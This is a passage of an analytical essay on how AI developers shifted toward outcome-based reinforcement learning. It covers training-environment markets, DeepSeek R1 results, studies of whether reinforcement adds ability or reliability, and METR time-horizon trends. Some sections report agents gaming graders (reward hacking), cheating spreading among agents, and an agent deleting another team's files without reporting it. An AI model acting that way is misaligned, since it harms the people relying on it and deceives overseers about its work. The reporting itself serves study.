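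At least one leading developer now puts research at the centre of its plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's share-offering document that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. According to him, the company says it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. This is one commentator's reading of one filing, and a company raising money has reason to emphasise its largest prospects.

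Developers also buy training on short tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI, and found growing demand for training on office tasks such as filing an expense report or updating a customer's record. A person finishes most of these in minutes. One founder said developers look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable.

A model also doesn't have to exceed human ability to be worth buying. At $100 an hour, an engineer's month on the billing project costs $16,000. If each attempt by a model costs $500, half of the attempts are as good as the engineer's work, and the company can tell which ones worked, a working system costs $1,000 on average. The company could also start a hundred such projects at once. Since profit alone doesn't require superhuman performance, the forecasts needed another assumption, such as Cotra's that developers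 race to build the most powerful model. Human-level work on long tasks may still require outcome rewards, because a model that only imitates may not recover from its own mistakes.

### Why agents were expected to replace tools

An older commercial argument concerns autonomy. In 2011 Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driving to a person. He called this a tool, in contrast to an agent, which carries out the action it has chosen. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that agents would outcompete tools in the market for two reasons.

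The first reason is speed. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, then accelerating everything else can make the process at most

$$\frac{1}{h}$$

times as fast, a result known as Amdahl's law. If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each trade, a trading program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. If engineers spend 16 of the billing project's 160 hours approving the model's decisions, the project can go at most ten times faster, even if the model works instantly. As models speed up, the human share of the remaining time grows, and so does the gain from removing people. Branwen expected firms to accept an AI that was worse in many respects if it was much cheaper or faster.

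His example from chess suggests that human supervision can also stop improving the work. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, people chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they picked from moves the program proposed. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the other team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

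The second reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to think and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would. Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because an agent that only communicates is a tool.

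Neither the argument about speed nor the one about learning settles how developers should train an agent. A model that has only imitated engineers' keystrokes can still act without approval, and Branwen notes that GPT-3, trained only on prediction, imitated agents well. The argument about speed is therefore a reason to expect fewer people approving an agent's actions, whatever the training method. The argument about learning comes closer to supporting outcome rewards, because the best time to stop thinking or run a test depends on the model's own abilities, which human demonstrations don't reflect.

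Branwen considered reinforcement a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. That fits the order in Cotra's recipe. Branwen also cited YouTube, which had already switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained by a policy gradient.

### The attraction of end-to-end training

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes a similar pull towards rewarding outcomes from inside a development team, though it argues that developers should resist it. A question-answering system might have three parts, which turn a question into web searches, pick out relevant passages and summarise them. If people have demonstrated each job separately, an engineer can say what each part is for and check how well it works.

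The developer then measures how readers rate the final answers and adjusts all three parts together to raise that rating, which is called end-to-end training. The first part might learn to write searches that no person would type but that bring up pages the second part handles well. Ratings would then go up, but nobody could judge a search by looking at it anymore.

Stuhlmüller and Byun thought a developer could almost always improve a given measure in this way. Joint training can reach any combination of settings, including the one that separate training produced, so the best combination can't score lower on that measure than the separately trained one. In practice, training may not find the best combination, and the improvement may not extend to anything the measure leaves out.

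They could also point to the history of computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems had replaced systems built from separate, hand-designed parts. In 2022, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* said that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement on measured results than for collecting feedback on process, and that researchers there leaned towards outcome-based methods even where those worked worse.

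Stuhlmüller and Byun still considered the question open. A system made of understandable parts could check each proposed change to itself and reject any that raised the overall score but made a part's purpose less clear. Laws requiring transparency could also help. But they acknowledged that their account assumes a fairly clear line between parts that have a role of their own and parts that don't. A developer under commercial pressure would have to enforce that line even when ignoring it would raise the score.

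### Does long work require long training?

Even if economically valuable work takes a long time, developers may not need to train models on whole projects of that length. In June 2022, Christiano expected early transformative systems to train on smaller tasks with short feedback loops, then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects. Many people would take part at first, and fewer as automation advanced.

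In Drexler's related picture, many separate AI services, each with a defined role, work together to produce a large result. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* points out that developers could still train each service on its own outcomes. They could reward a half-hour bug fix for passing a set of tests, just as they could reward a month-long project for its outcome. Dividing work among services therefore weakens the case for long training episodes much more than the case for rewarding outcomes.

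Training on whole projects would be very expensive. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether automating month-long jobs would require month-long training environments, and expected the cost to be astronomical. Erdil and colleagues make a rough estimate of the cost per task by multiplying the tokens in an attempt by the price per token and the number of attempts that training compares. With 500,000 tokens per attempt, a price of $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts, one task costs $480 each time a developer trains on it.

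If every hour of an engineer's work instead takes the model a million tokens, in line with Ord's guess for software tasks, the billing project takes 160 million tokens. One attempt costs $2,400, and 64 attempts cost about $154,000. Prices fall quickly, but the wait is harder to avoid. At 100 tokens a second, a single attempt takes more than 18 days.

Composition takes fewer resources, but it can fail where parts interact. Suppose the billing software has 20 parts, and each has a 99% chance of working by itself. All 20 then work 82% of the time. Now suppose that any two parts also have a 1% chance of clashing, for instance because one rounds each line of an invoice and the other rounds only the total. There are 190 pairs, so the whole system works 12% of the time. If a good design leaves only 30 pairs that can affect each other, it works 61% of the time. Choosing such a design is much of the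 skill in a long project, and practice on the separate parts doesn't teach it.

Short training tasks can also reward the wrong habits. An engineer who spends 20 minutes explaining an odd database field may save her colleagues a day in the third week of a project. In a half-hour training task, those 20 minutes add nothing to the reward unless a rater happens to value the explanation, so a model won't learn the habit there if it hasn't already learned it from people.

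Cheating can also spread through large groups of agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, that could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so in 94% of cases after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat. The effect persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record.

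Hundreds of agents sharing a project can therefore be less honest as a group than tests of each agent alone would suggest. A developer could respond by rewarding the result of the whole group's work, at least occasionally. If Epoch is right about long tasks, a little training on full-length projects may be enough.

### What developers said they were doing

From 2024 onwards, developers openly made outcome-based reinforcement a major part of training. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, having trained it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. OpenAI said the model kept improving with more computation for reinforcement and with more time to think.

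DeepSeek gave a reason much closer to the argument of 2022. In its 2025 paper on the R1 models, it explained that it had skipped human examples of reasoning for R1-Zero because it suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored, which is the supposed ceiling on imitation. DeepSeek still used imitation for R1 itself, adding example solutions before reinforcement, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read.

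David Silver, who had led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made a general case for learning from experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that in mathematics, programming and science, developers had used up, or soon would use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that this data could not include theorems and technologies nobody had discovered yet. They expected future agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years.

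Silver and Sutton wanted rewards to come from measurements such as a patient's heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a material. A person could still supply the reward, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good. They objected to having an expert judge the recipe without baking it, because a model trained that way can't discover recipes that the expert underrates. Byrnes and Farquhar's dispute about step ratings was over the same question, and Silver and Sutton firmly favoured outcomes. Their essay proposes a research programme, and both had spent their careers on reinforcement learning, so it is better evidence of what influential researchers wanted than of what would work.

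### What they bought

Developers' spending is stronger evidence than their stated intentions. To train a model by reinforcement on computer work, a developer needs an environment where the model can act without affecting anyone, such as a copy of a software project or an imitation of a shopping website. It also needs tasks, each made up of an instruction and a grader that scores what the model has done. The grader is usually a program or an AI judge with written criteria. A market for environments and tasks has developed, and Barber and Denain collected prices from buyers and sellers.

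| What the developer buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Replica of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Close replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | Mostly $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| A supplier's contract for three months | Often six or seven figures |

A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report in *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is still far less than OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computation for research and development, which they put at about $19 billion.

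Developers outsource much of this work because copying existing websites is slow and routine, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Investors and older suppliers responded to the demand. Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). The same week, Bespoke Labs, whose backers include insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, raised $40 million to build environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

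Developers use these environments mainly for reinforcement learning. An employee at one supplier estimated that 10 to 20 times as many requests are for training as for benchmarks. Some developers also collect successful attempts and train models to imitate them. A founder told Barber and Denain that companies trailing the leaders use this filtered imitation more, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up.

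The tasks have been far shorter than the work in the economic premise. Erdil and colleagues report that attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, averaged about 20,000 tokens. In August 2025, attempts at the most advanced training tasks averaged around 100,000 tokens, and if the trend continued, they would average half a million a year later. If a task of over an hour takes a million tokens, as Ord guessed, even half a million is far less than a day's work would take.

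Erdil and colleagues also predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They assumed that a developer would use each task in five training runs, for a total computing cost of $2,400, and reasoned that spending that much on a $100 task would be wasteful. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks and would benefit if customers agreed. When Barber and Denain asked about prices, most were still below a few thousand dollars.

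Interviewees expected tasks to get longer, but one founder's example of a long task was working through several browser tabs and then submitting something, which would take much closer to an hour than a month. Developers can't simply buy harder tasks, because the model learns nothing if every attempt fails. Several interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. The useful tasks are always near the limit of what the current model can do, so their length has to grow with its ability.

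### Developers still pay for human expertise

Developers kept buying human work. *本周AI项目推荐* (黄, 2026) cites an estimate from Handshake, a data supplier, that several leading AI companies each spend close to $1 billion a year on "human data", which includes demonstrations and ratings by experts. Forbes put the spending of the six largest Chinese developers with American data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The market was already large in 2024, when SemiAnalysis puts the revenue of Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers, at more than $1.4 billion.

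These sums are partial evidence against the forecast that developers would move from imitation to rewarding results. Companies would be unlikely to pay experts so much for demonstrations if models had little left to learn from them. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that the use of imitation had been growing for some skills, such as using software tools while reasoning. Imitation requires only one good example, while reinforcement requires a reliable grader and attempts that differ in quality.

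But the spending totals mix several kinds of work. The Forbes figure includes some training environments, for which EconoTimes found no separate estimate. Experts also write tasks and scoring criteria, and a doctor who rates a finished treatment plan supplies an outcome-based reward, though an imperfect one. Demonstrations can also bring a model to the 2% success rate at which reinforcement becomes useful. The spending shows that developers still need people, but without a breakdown we can't tell whether they need them more to provide demonstrations or to judge results.

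### Where a good score is hard to buy

Even in programming, outcome rewards based on tests don't capture everything a customer values. In the same interviews, a researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same tests, although some make better engineering choices than others. For the long-range forecasts and policy questions that interested Ought, developers can't buy a quick grader at all.

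Where a grader exists, models may learn to pass it by cheating. A model may search the internet for a published solution, or look through a project's later history for a version where the bug is already fixed. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to such reward hacking as one of the main signs of a good environment. Suppliers needed many rounds of testing to close these loopholes, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

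Cheating also makes a finished model less useful. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using and did not report it.

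OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Gray Swan recorded rates of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

The tracker does not identify what causes the cheating. All four companies use reinforcement, so that alone can't explain why their rates differ so much. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, which suggests that a developer can reduce cheating substantially from one version to the next.

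If agents often fake their results, customers have to check them, and the time this takes limits how much agents can speed up a project. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 6% of them as reward hacking and 17% as destructive actions, and rated about a fifth of the incidents as costly to repair or worse. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the collection shows what kinds of damage users report but not how common they are.

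Developers have mostly responded by looking for scores that are harder to cheat. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero's reasoning with fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format, rather than with a learned reward model, because it found that such models are prone to reward hacking in long training runs. The rules made the reward more trustworthy but restricted training to problems whose answers a rule could check.

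## What has outcome reinforcement added since 2024?

Rules that check a final answer work well for competition mathematics, where the answer is usually a number, and for programming exercises, where a computer can run tests. Developers had their first big successes with outcome rewards for language models in these two fields. The resulting systems are called reasoning models because they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

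The earliest example was OpenAI's o1, which *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares with GPT-4o on the AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong American high-school students. In a single attempt, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74.4%. A majority vote over 64 attempts, a simple form of run-time search, raised GPT-4o only to 13.4%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 beat the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited. On some writing tasks, however, human judges did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o.

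OpenAI disclosed little about the training beyond its use of large-scale reinforcement. The announcement omits the number of problems, the form of the reward, and whether the model first imitated examples of reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between the two models comes from reinforcement.

### R1-Zero, trained without examples of reasoning

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published much more. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A policy gradient method then compared each attempt with the others at the same question. Fixed rules determined the reward from the final answer and the format, so it did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

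R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches, although its reinforcement training included no examples of this behavior and no direct reward for it.

The most useful comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same pretrained model by more ordinary methods, mostly imitation followed by some reinforcement. The table also includes R1, the finished product, which DeepSeek trained with both imitation and reinforcement in several stages.

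| Test (score in %) | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming exercises | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

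R1-Zero improved most on short problems with checkable answers and hardly at all on real software bugs. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement on software engineering because attempts took so long to evaluate that they slowed the whole training run. Attempts at the billing project would have taken far longer to evaluate.

R1-Zero may also have learned from examples of reasoning before reinforcement began, because the web pages in DeepSeek's pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, the team applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before o1. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had trained in the usual way. The method evidently does not depend on copying o1, though the gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's.

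R1's training stages show how much imitation can do when the examples are good. DeepSeek first trained the base model to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which brought it to 59.0% on the AIME. Reinforcement raised this to 74.0%, and another stage each of imitation and reinforcement raised it to 79.8%.

### Why DeepSeek gave up step rewards and tree search

DeepSeek also tried two of the substitutes for outcome rewards. The first was a reward model that scored individual steps. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right. Labels produced by models were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps. The policy also found ways to exploit the reward model, and repeatedly retraining that model complicated the process. The team still thought such models useful for ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues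 had used theirs.

The second was tree search in the style of AlphaGo. DeepSeek had the model split its answers into marked parts, searched over the parts with the help of a value model, and trained both models on what the search found. A language model has far more possible continuations than a Go player has moves, so the team limited how far each branch could expand, but the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also too inaccurate for repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving the results.

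Guo and colleagues say that these failures do not prove the approaches unworkable. But outcome rewards worked best in practice at one company that had tried all three methods and had no obvious reason to favour any of them.

### Copying a reinforced model

Imitating R1 improved a smaller model more than reinforcement did. DeepSeek reinforced Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps. It also trained a model of the same size purely by imitation, on 800,000 examples generated with R1.

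| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Imitation of R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Two projects in early 2025, s1 and LIMO, needed far fewer examples. The s1 team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models. LIMO used 817 examples, drawing on R1 among other sources. Both models solved about 57% of the 2024 AIME problems. Training on about a thousand examples therefore improved a model of this size more than DeepSeek's entire reinforcement run had, although s1 and LIMO had the advantage of starting from a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions.

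The likely explanation is that the model already had most of the knowledge and had to learn to use it at length, as Morris and colleagues' experiment with 13 adjustable numbers suggested. This makes imitation look stronger than the 2022 forecasts assumed.

Guo and colleagues report that models trained on a strong teacher's outputs consistently did better than models trained on human-written data. They suggest that human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a learner needs to see. R1 could supply examples of these steps because reinforcement had already made them common in its outputs.

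The best of the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME, against R1's 79.8%. Distillation lets a developer catch up cheaply with a stronger model. But a developer that already has the strongest model has no better one to copy, so it must get better demonstrations from search, people or further reinforcement. DeepSeek similarly concluded that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement.

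### Does reinforcement add ability or only reliability?

A reinforced model may score higher in one attempt because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more consistently solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers distinguish the two by comparing the original and reinforced models' coverage, which is how many problems each solves at least once in many attempts.

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After reinforcement, it solves six of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 54%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the original model will almost certainly solve all ten, while the reinforced model will still solve only six.

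In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The reinforced models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its reinforced version did. In another experiment, reinforcement raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell.

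Lucky guesses probably don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 of the school problems that were hardest for it, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern also held in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by chance. They also found that the original model assigned the reinforced model's solutions as high a probability as its own more typical answers, but they tested this on only two problems, so it adds little.

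In the same study, a model distilled from R1 solved more problems than the pretrained model it started from, however many attempts the two were given. Imitation widened the range of problems the model could solve because it was imitating a stronger one, while reinforcement narrowed that range. This is almost the reverse of what the 2022 argument would suggest.

All of these experiments used fairly small models and short problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement would change the result, and thought models might discover more if they could interact with an environment over many turns.

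### Longer training, and a closer look at the gains

ProRL, an Nvidia project published a month later, reported the opposite. Researchers there trained a small model with reinforcement for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. The model then solved some problems that the original had failed every time in many attempts.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 reinforced models, including a later version of ProRL's model, with the models their developers had started from. Each model attempted every problem eight times under a token limit, and an attempt that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. A model's score is the share of attempts it finishes multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are right. If a model goes from finishing 60% of its attempts to 90%, and 80% of its finished answers are right both times, its score rises from 48% to 72%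 although its answers are no more accurate.

Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement came from finishing answers within the token limit. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the original models often ran out of room, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in scores. For ProRL's model, it accounted for the entire gain on physics problems at the limit used in training. With 64,000 tokens, the original models closed most of the gap without reinforcement.

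Sixteen of the 20 models had started from originals that already finished nearly all their attempts. In all 16, reinforcement made the finished answers to physics problems more accurate, by about three percentage points on average. Yang also looked for problems that the reinforced model solved but the original got wrong in all eight of its finished attempts. These problems, minus the reverse cases, never added more than 2.1 points to the score. Of 144 physics problems that only the reinforced model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the reasoning.

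These results fit Yue's conclusion better than ProRL's, but they don't measure everything reinforcement can add. Every original model in the comparison was already a reasoning model, and several had been distilled from R1, so all of them had gained something from reinforcement before the experiment began.

### Experiments where the pretraining is known

It is hard to know whether an ordinary language model's strategy is new, because nobody can search all of its training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by inventing an artificial language and pretraining a small model only on that language.

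In this language, rules replace one letter with several, such as *b* with *dff*, and the model learns to apply them in both directions. After pretraining, it must reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. The reward depends on whether the output has the right format and ends with the target, not on whether each step follows the rules. The researchers made some problems too long to solve within the limit by applying one rule at a time. To solve those, the model needs shortcuts that combine several rules in one step, and its pretraining included no such shortcuts.

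On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. The reinforced model learned to solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at applying the ordinary rules, then replaced them with valid shortcuts over thousands of training steps. A third model, trained to imitate its own successful attempts, improved faster at first but then stopped improving, and it used many more invalid shortcuts.

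The difference probably comes from the failed attempts. Imitation copies every step of a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm, while reinforcement discourages steps that are more common in failures. This supports the earlier suggestion that failures are part of why the policy gradient works better than filtered imitation.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. They first taught it by imitation to remove one component at a time, then trained it with outcome reinforcement. They tested it on four levels of circuits that were too long to simplify one component at a time, with 40 circuits per level. With 16 attempts per circuit, the reinforced model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them at the four levels. The model trained only by imitation rarely solved any, even in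 1,024 attempts. On seven of the nine circuits that the researchers checked for it, the reinforced model also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never required.

This is good evidence that outcome rewards can build methods that were effectively absent before. It conflicts with Yang's result less than it seems to, because the long problems are hard due to the token limit, and Yang's accounting would mostly attribute success on them to finishing in time. The shortcuts are still real operations that the model had never seen. Whether they count as new ability depends partly on whether doing in one step what used to take five is a new skill, as it often is for engineers.

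Imitation was also essential in the experiment. Reinforcement reliably produced shortcuts only when the pretraining data had contained long runs of contractions, not when the same number of contractions were scattered among other steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a related argument, that reinforcement makes a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, which lets it complete chains of reasoning it could not complete before. The earlier example of four design decisions works the same way.

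Another way to widen the range of problems a model can solve is to give it a little help where all its attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models. Ordinary reinforcement left the share of mathematics problems solved in 256 attempts almost unchanged, 0.5 points lower on average. In their own method, the researchers found problems that a model rarely or never solved, had a stronger teacher write solutions to 20 of them, trained the model to imitate these, and then reinforced it. After three rounds, the share solved in 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than for the original models. Some of this gain came from the teacher's solutions, so the result supports combining imitation and reinforcement more than it supports either alone.

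### Why reliability matters more as tasks get longer

Even if reinforcement only makes existing abilities more reliable, the effect on long work could be enormous. Suppose a model gets through each hour of the billing project without a fatal mistake 90% of the time. Its chance of completing all 160 hours is

$$0.9^{160}\approx 0.000005\%,$$

or about one in 21 million. If reinforcement raises the hourly figure to 99%, the chance becomes 20%.

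The original model could already complete the project in the sense that Yue and colleagues use, because it would succeed at least once given enough attempts. At $500 an attempt, one success would cost more than $10 billion on average. A developer can make up for low reliability on a short problem by running a few hundred attempts, but this is impossible for a month of work, so a gain in reliability there is indistinguishable from a gain in ability.

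As in the earlier 1,000-step task, the company could avoid most of this cost if it could check the work regularly and redo only the parts that went wrong. Reliability therefore matters most on long tasks whose intermediate results are hard to check. It doesn't help with a project that includes a step the model never gets right.

Finishing matters for similar reasons. A model that works without direction until it runs out of time or money has failed at the task, even if it has the knowledge to complete it. Yang's distinction between finishing a task and having the knowledge to do it is useful for studying what training does, but it makes no practical difference to a customer waiting for billing software.

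### Imitation and reinforcement on agent tasks

Direct comparisons of imitation and outcome reinforcement on the same agent tasks are rarer and smaller than those on mathematics. *KARL* (2026) used reinforcement to train an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, to find information and use it to answer questions. After three rounds, one attempt by the trained model scored as well as the best of eight by the original, and the better of two attempts beat the original's best of 16. The model also began to solve some training tasks it had previously failed.

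*KARL* takes this as evidence of new ability. The result is suggestive, but the comparison stops at 16 attempts, and in Yue's experiments the original models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has only a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. The result does show how many attempts training can save on agent tasks, where each attempt takes many steps.

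In a small study from November 2026, imitation helped much more than reinforcement. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 artificial cases in which a model must work out why another AI model's training went wrong. A program grades the diagnosis and gives partial credit. On the harder cases, the untrained model scored 0.311 out of 1. Imitating 1,200 correct examples raised this to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement on the untrained model left it at 0.314. Adding reinforcement after imitation gave only modest further gains, on cases unlike those in training.

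Fifteen steps is very few compared with R1-Zero's more than 10,000, and the whole study cost $8.69 in computing. The cases also followed 30 patterns, so 1,200 examples would have covered each about 40 times. Month-long engineering projects don't offer anything close to that coverage. Even so, the result is a good reason not to credit reinforcement with everything, because imitation can produce most of the performance at very low cost when good demonstrations exist and the tasks resemble each other.

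### How long are the tasks that models can now complete?

METR has the longest series of measurements of performance on long tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Progress then sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach the billing project's 160 hours in about nine months.

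The acceleration began around the time developers adopted outcome-based reinforcement on a large scale. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* connects the two. It predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the rest of the budget. As of November 2026, METR's figures showed no such slowdown. The timing is consistent with reinforcement having caused the acceleration, but developers were also building larger models and better software for running agents.

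A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds only half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours, so a company can't hand it three days of work and rely on the result. If its failure rate were constant, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take people less than 24 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would require a great many very short tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people assess the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

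### Where success is harder to check

If outcome rewards caused much of the recent progress, models should have improved most where developers can check outcomes. Results from METR's newer tests broadly fit this prediction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

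Research ability is particularly important because Cotra's transformative systems were supposed to advance science. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this ability with eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code. Every model used the same coding agent. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

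The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (range 1.15 to 4.37). A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' computing efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, however, showed no acceleration, so the size of the recent jump depends heavily on the choice of measure.

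This is superhuman performance on a long task by one reasonable standard, since each model could use up to 120 hours. But only about three experts attempted each problem, and the model could learn from the experiments' numerical results as it worked. The test did not include choosing which problem to work on. Anthropic tested something closer to that choice by asking models which of two research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with human researchers' verdicts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers themselves scored an estimated 77%.

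A model can therefore run a series of experiments better than an expert and still be mediocre at judging which research is worth doing. This would be expected if training rewards results that arrive quickly. It might also have a simpler cause, since even human researchers disagree about proposals and there is less evidence that clearly shows which ones are good.

### Proofs that nobody had demonstrated

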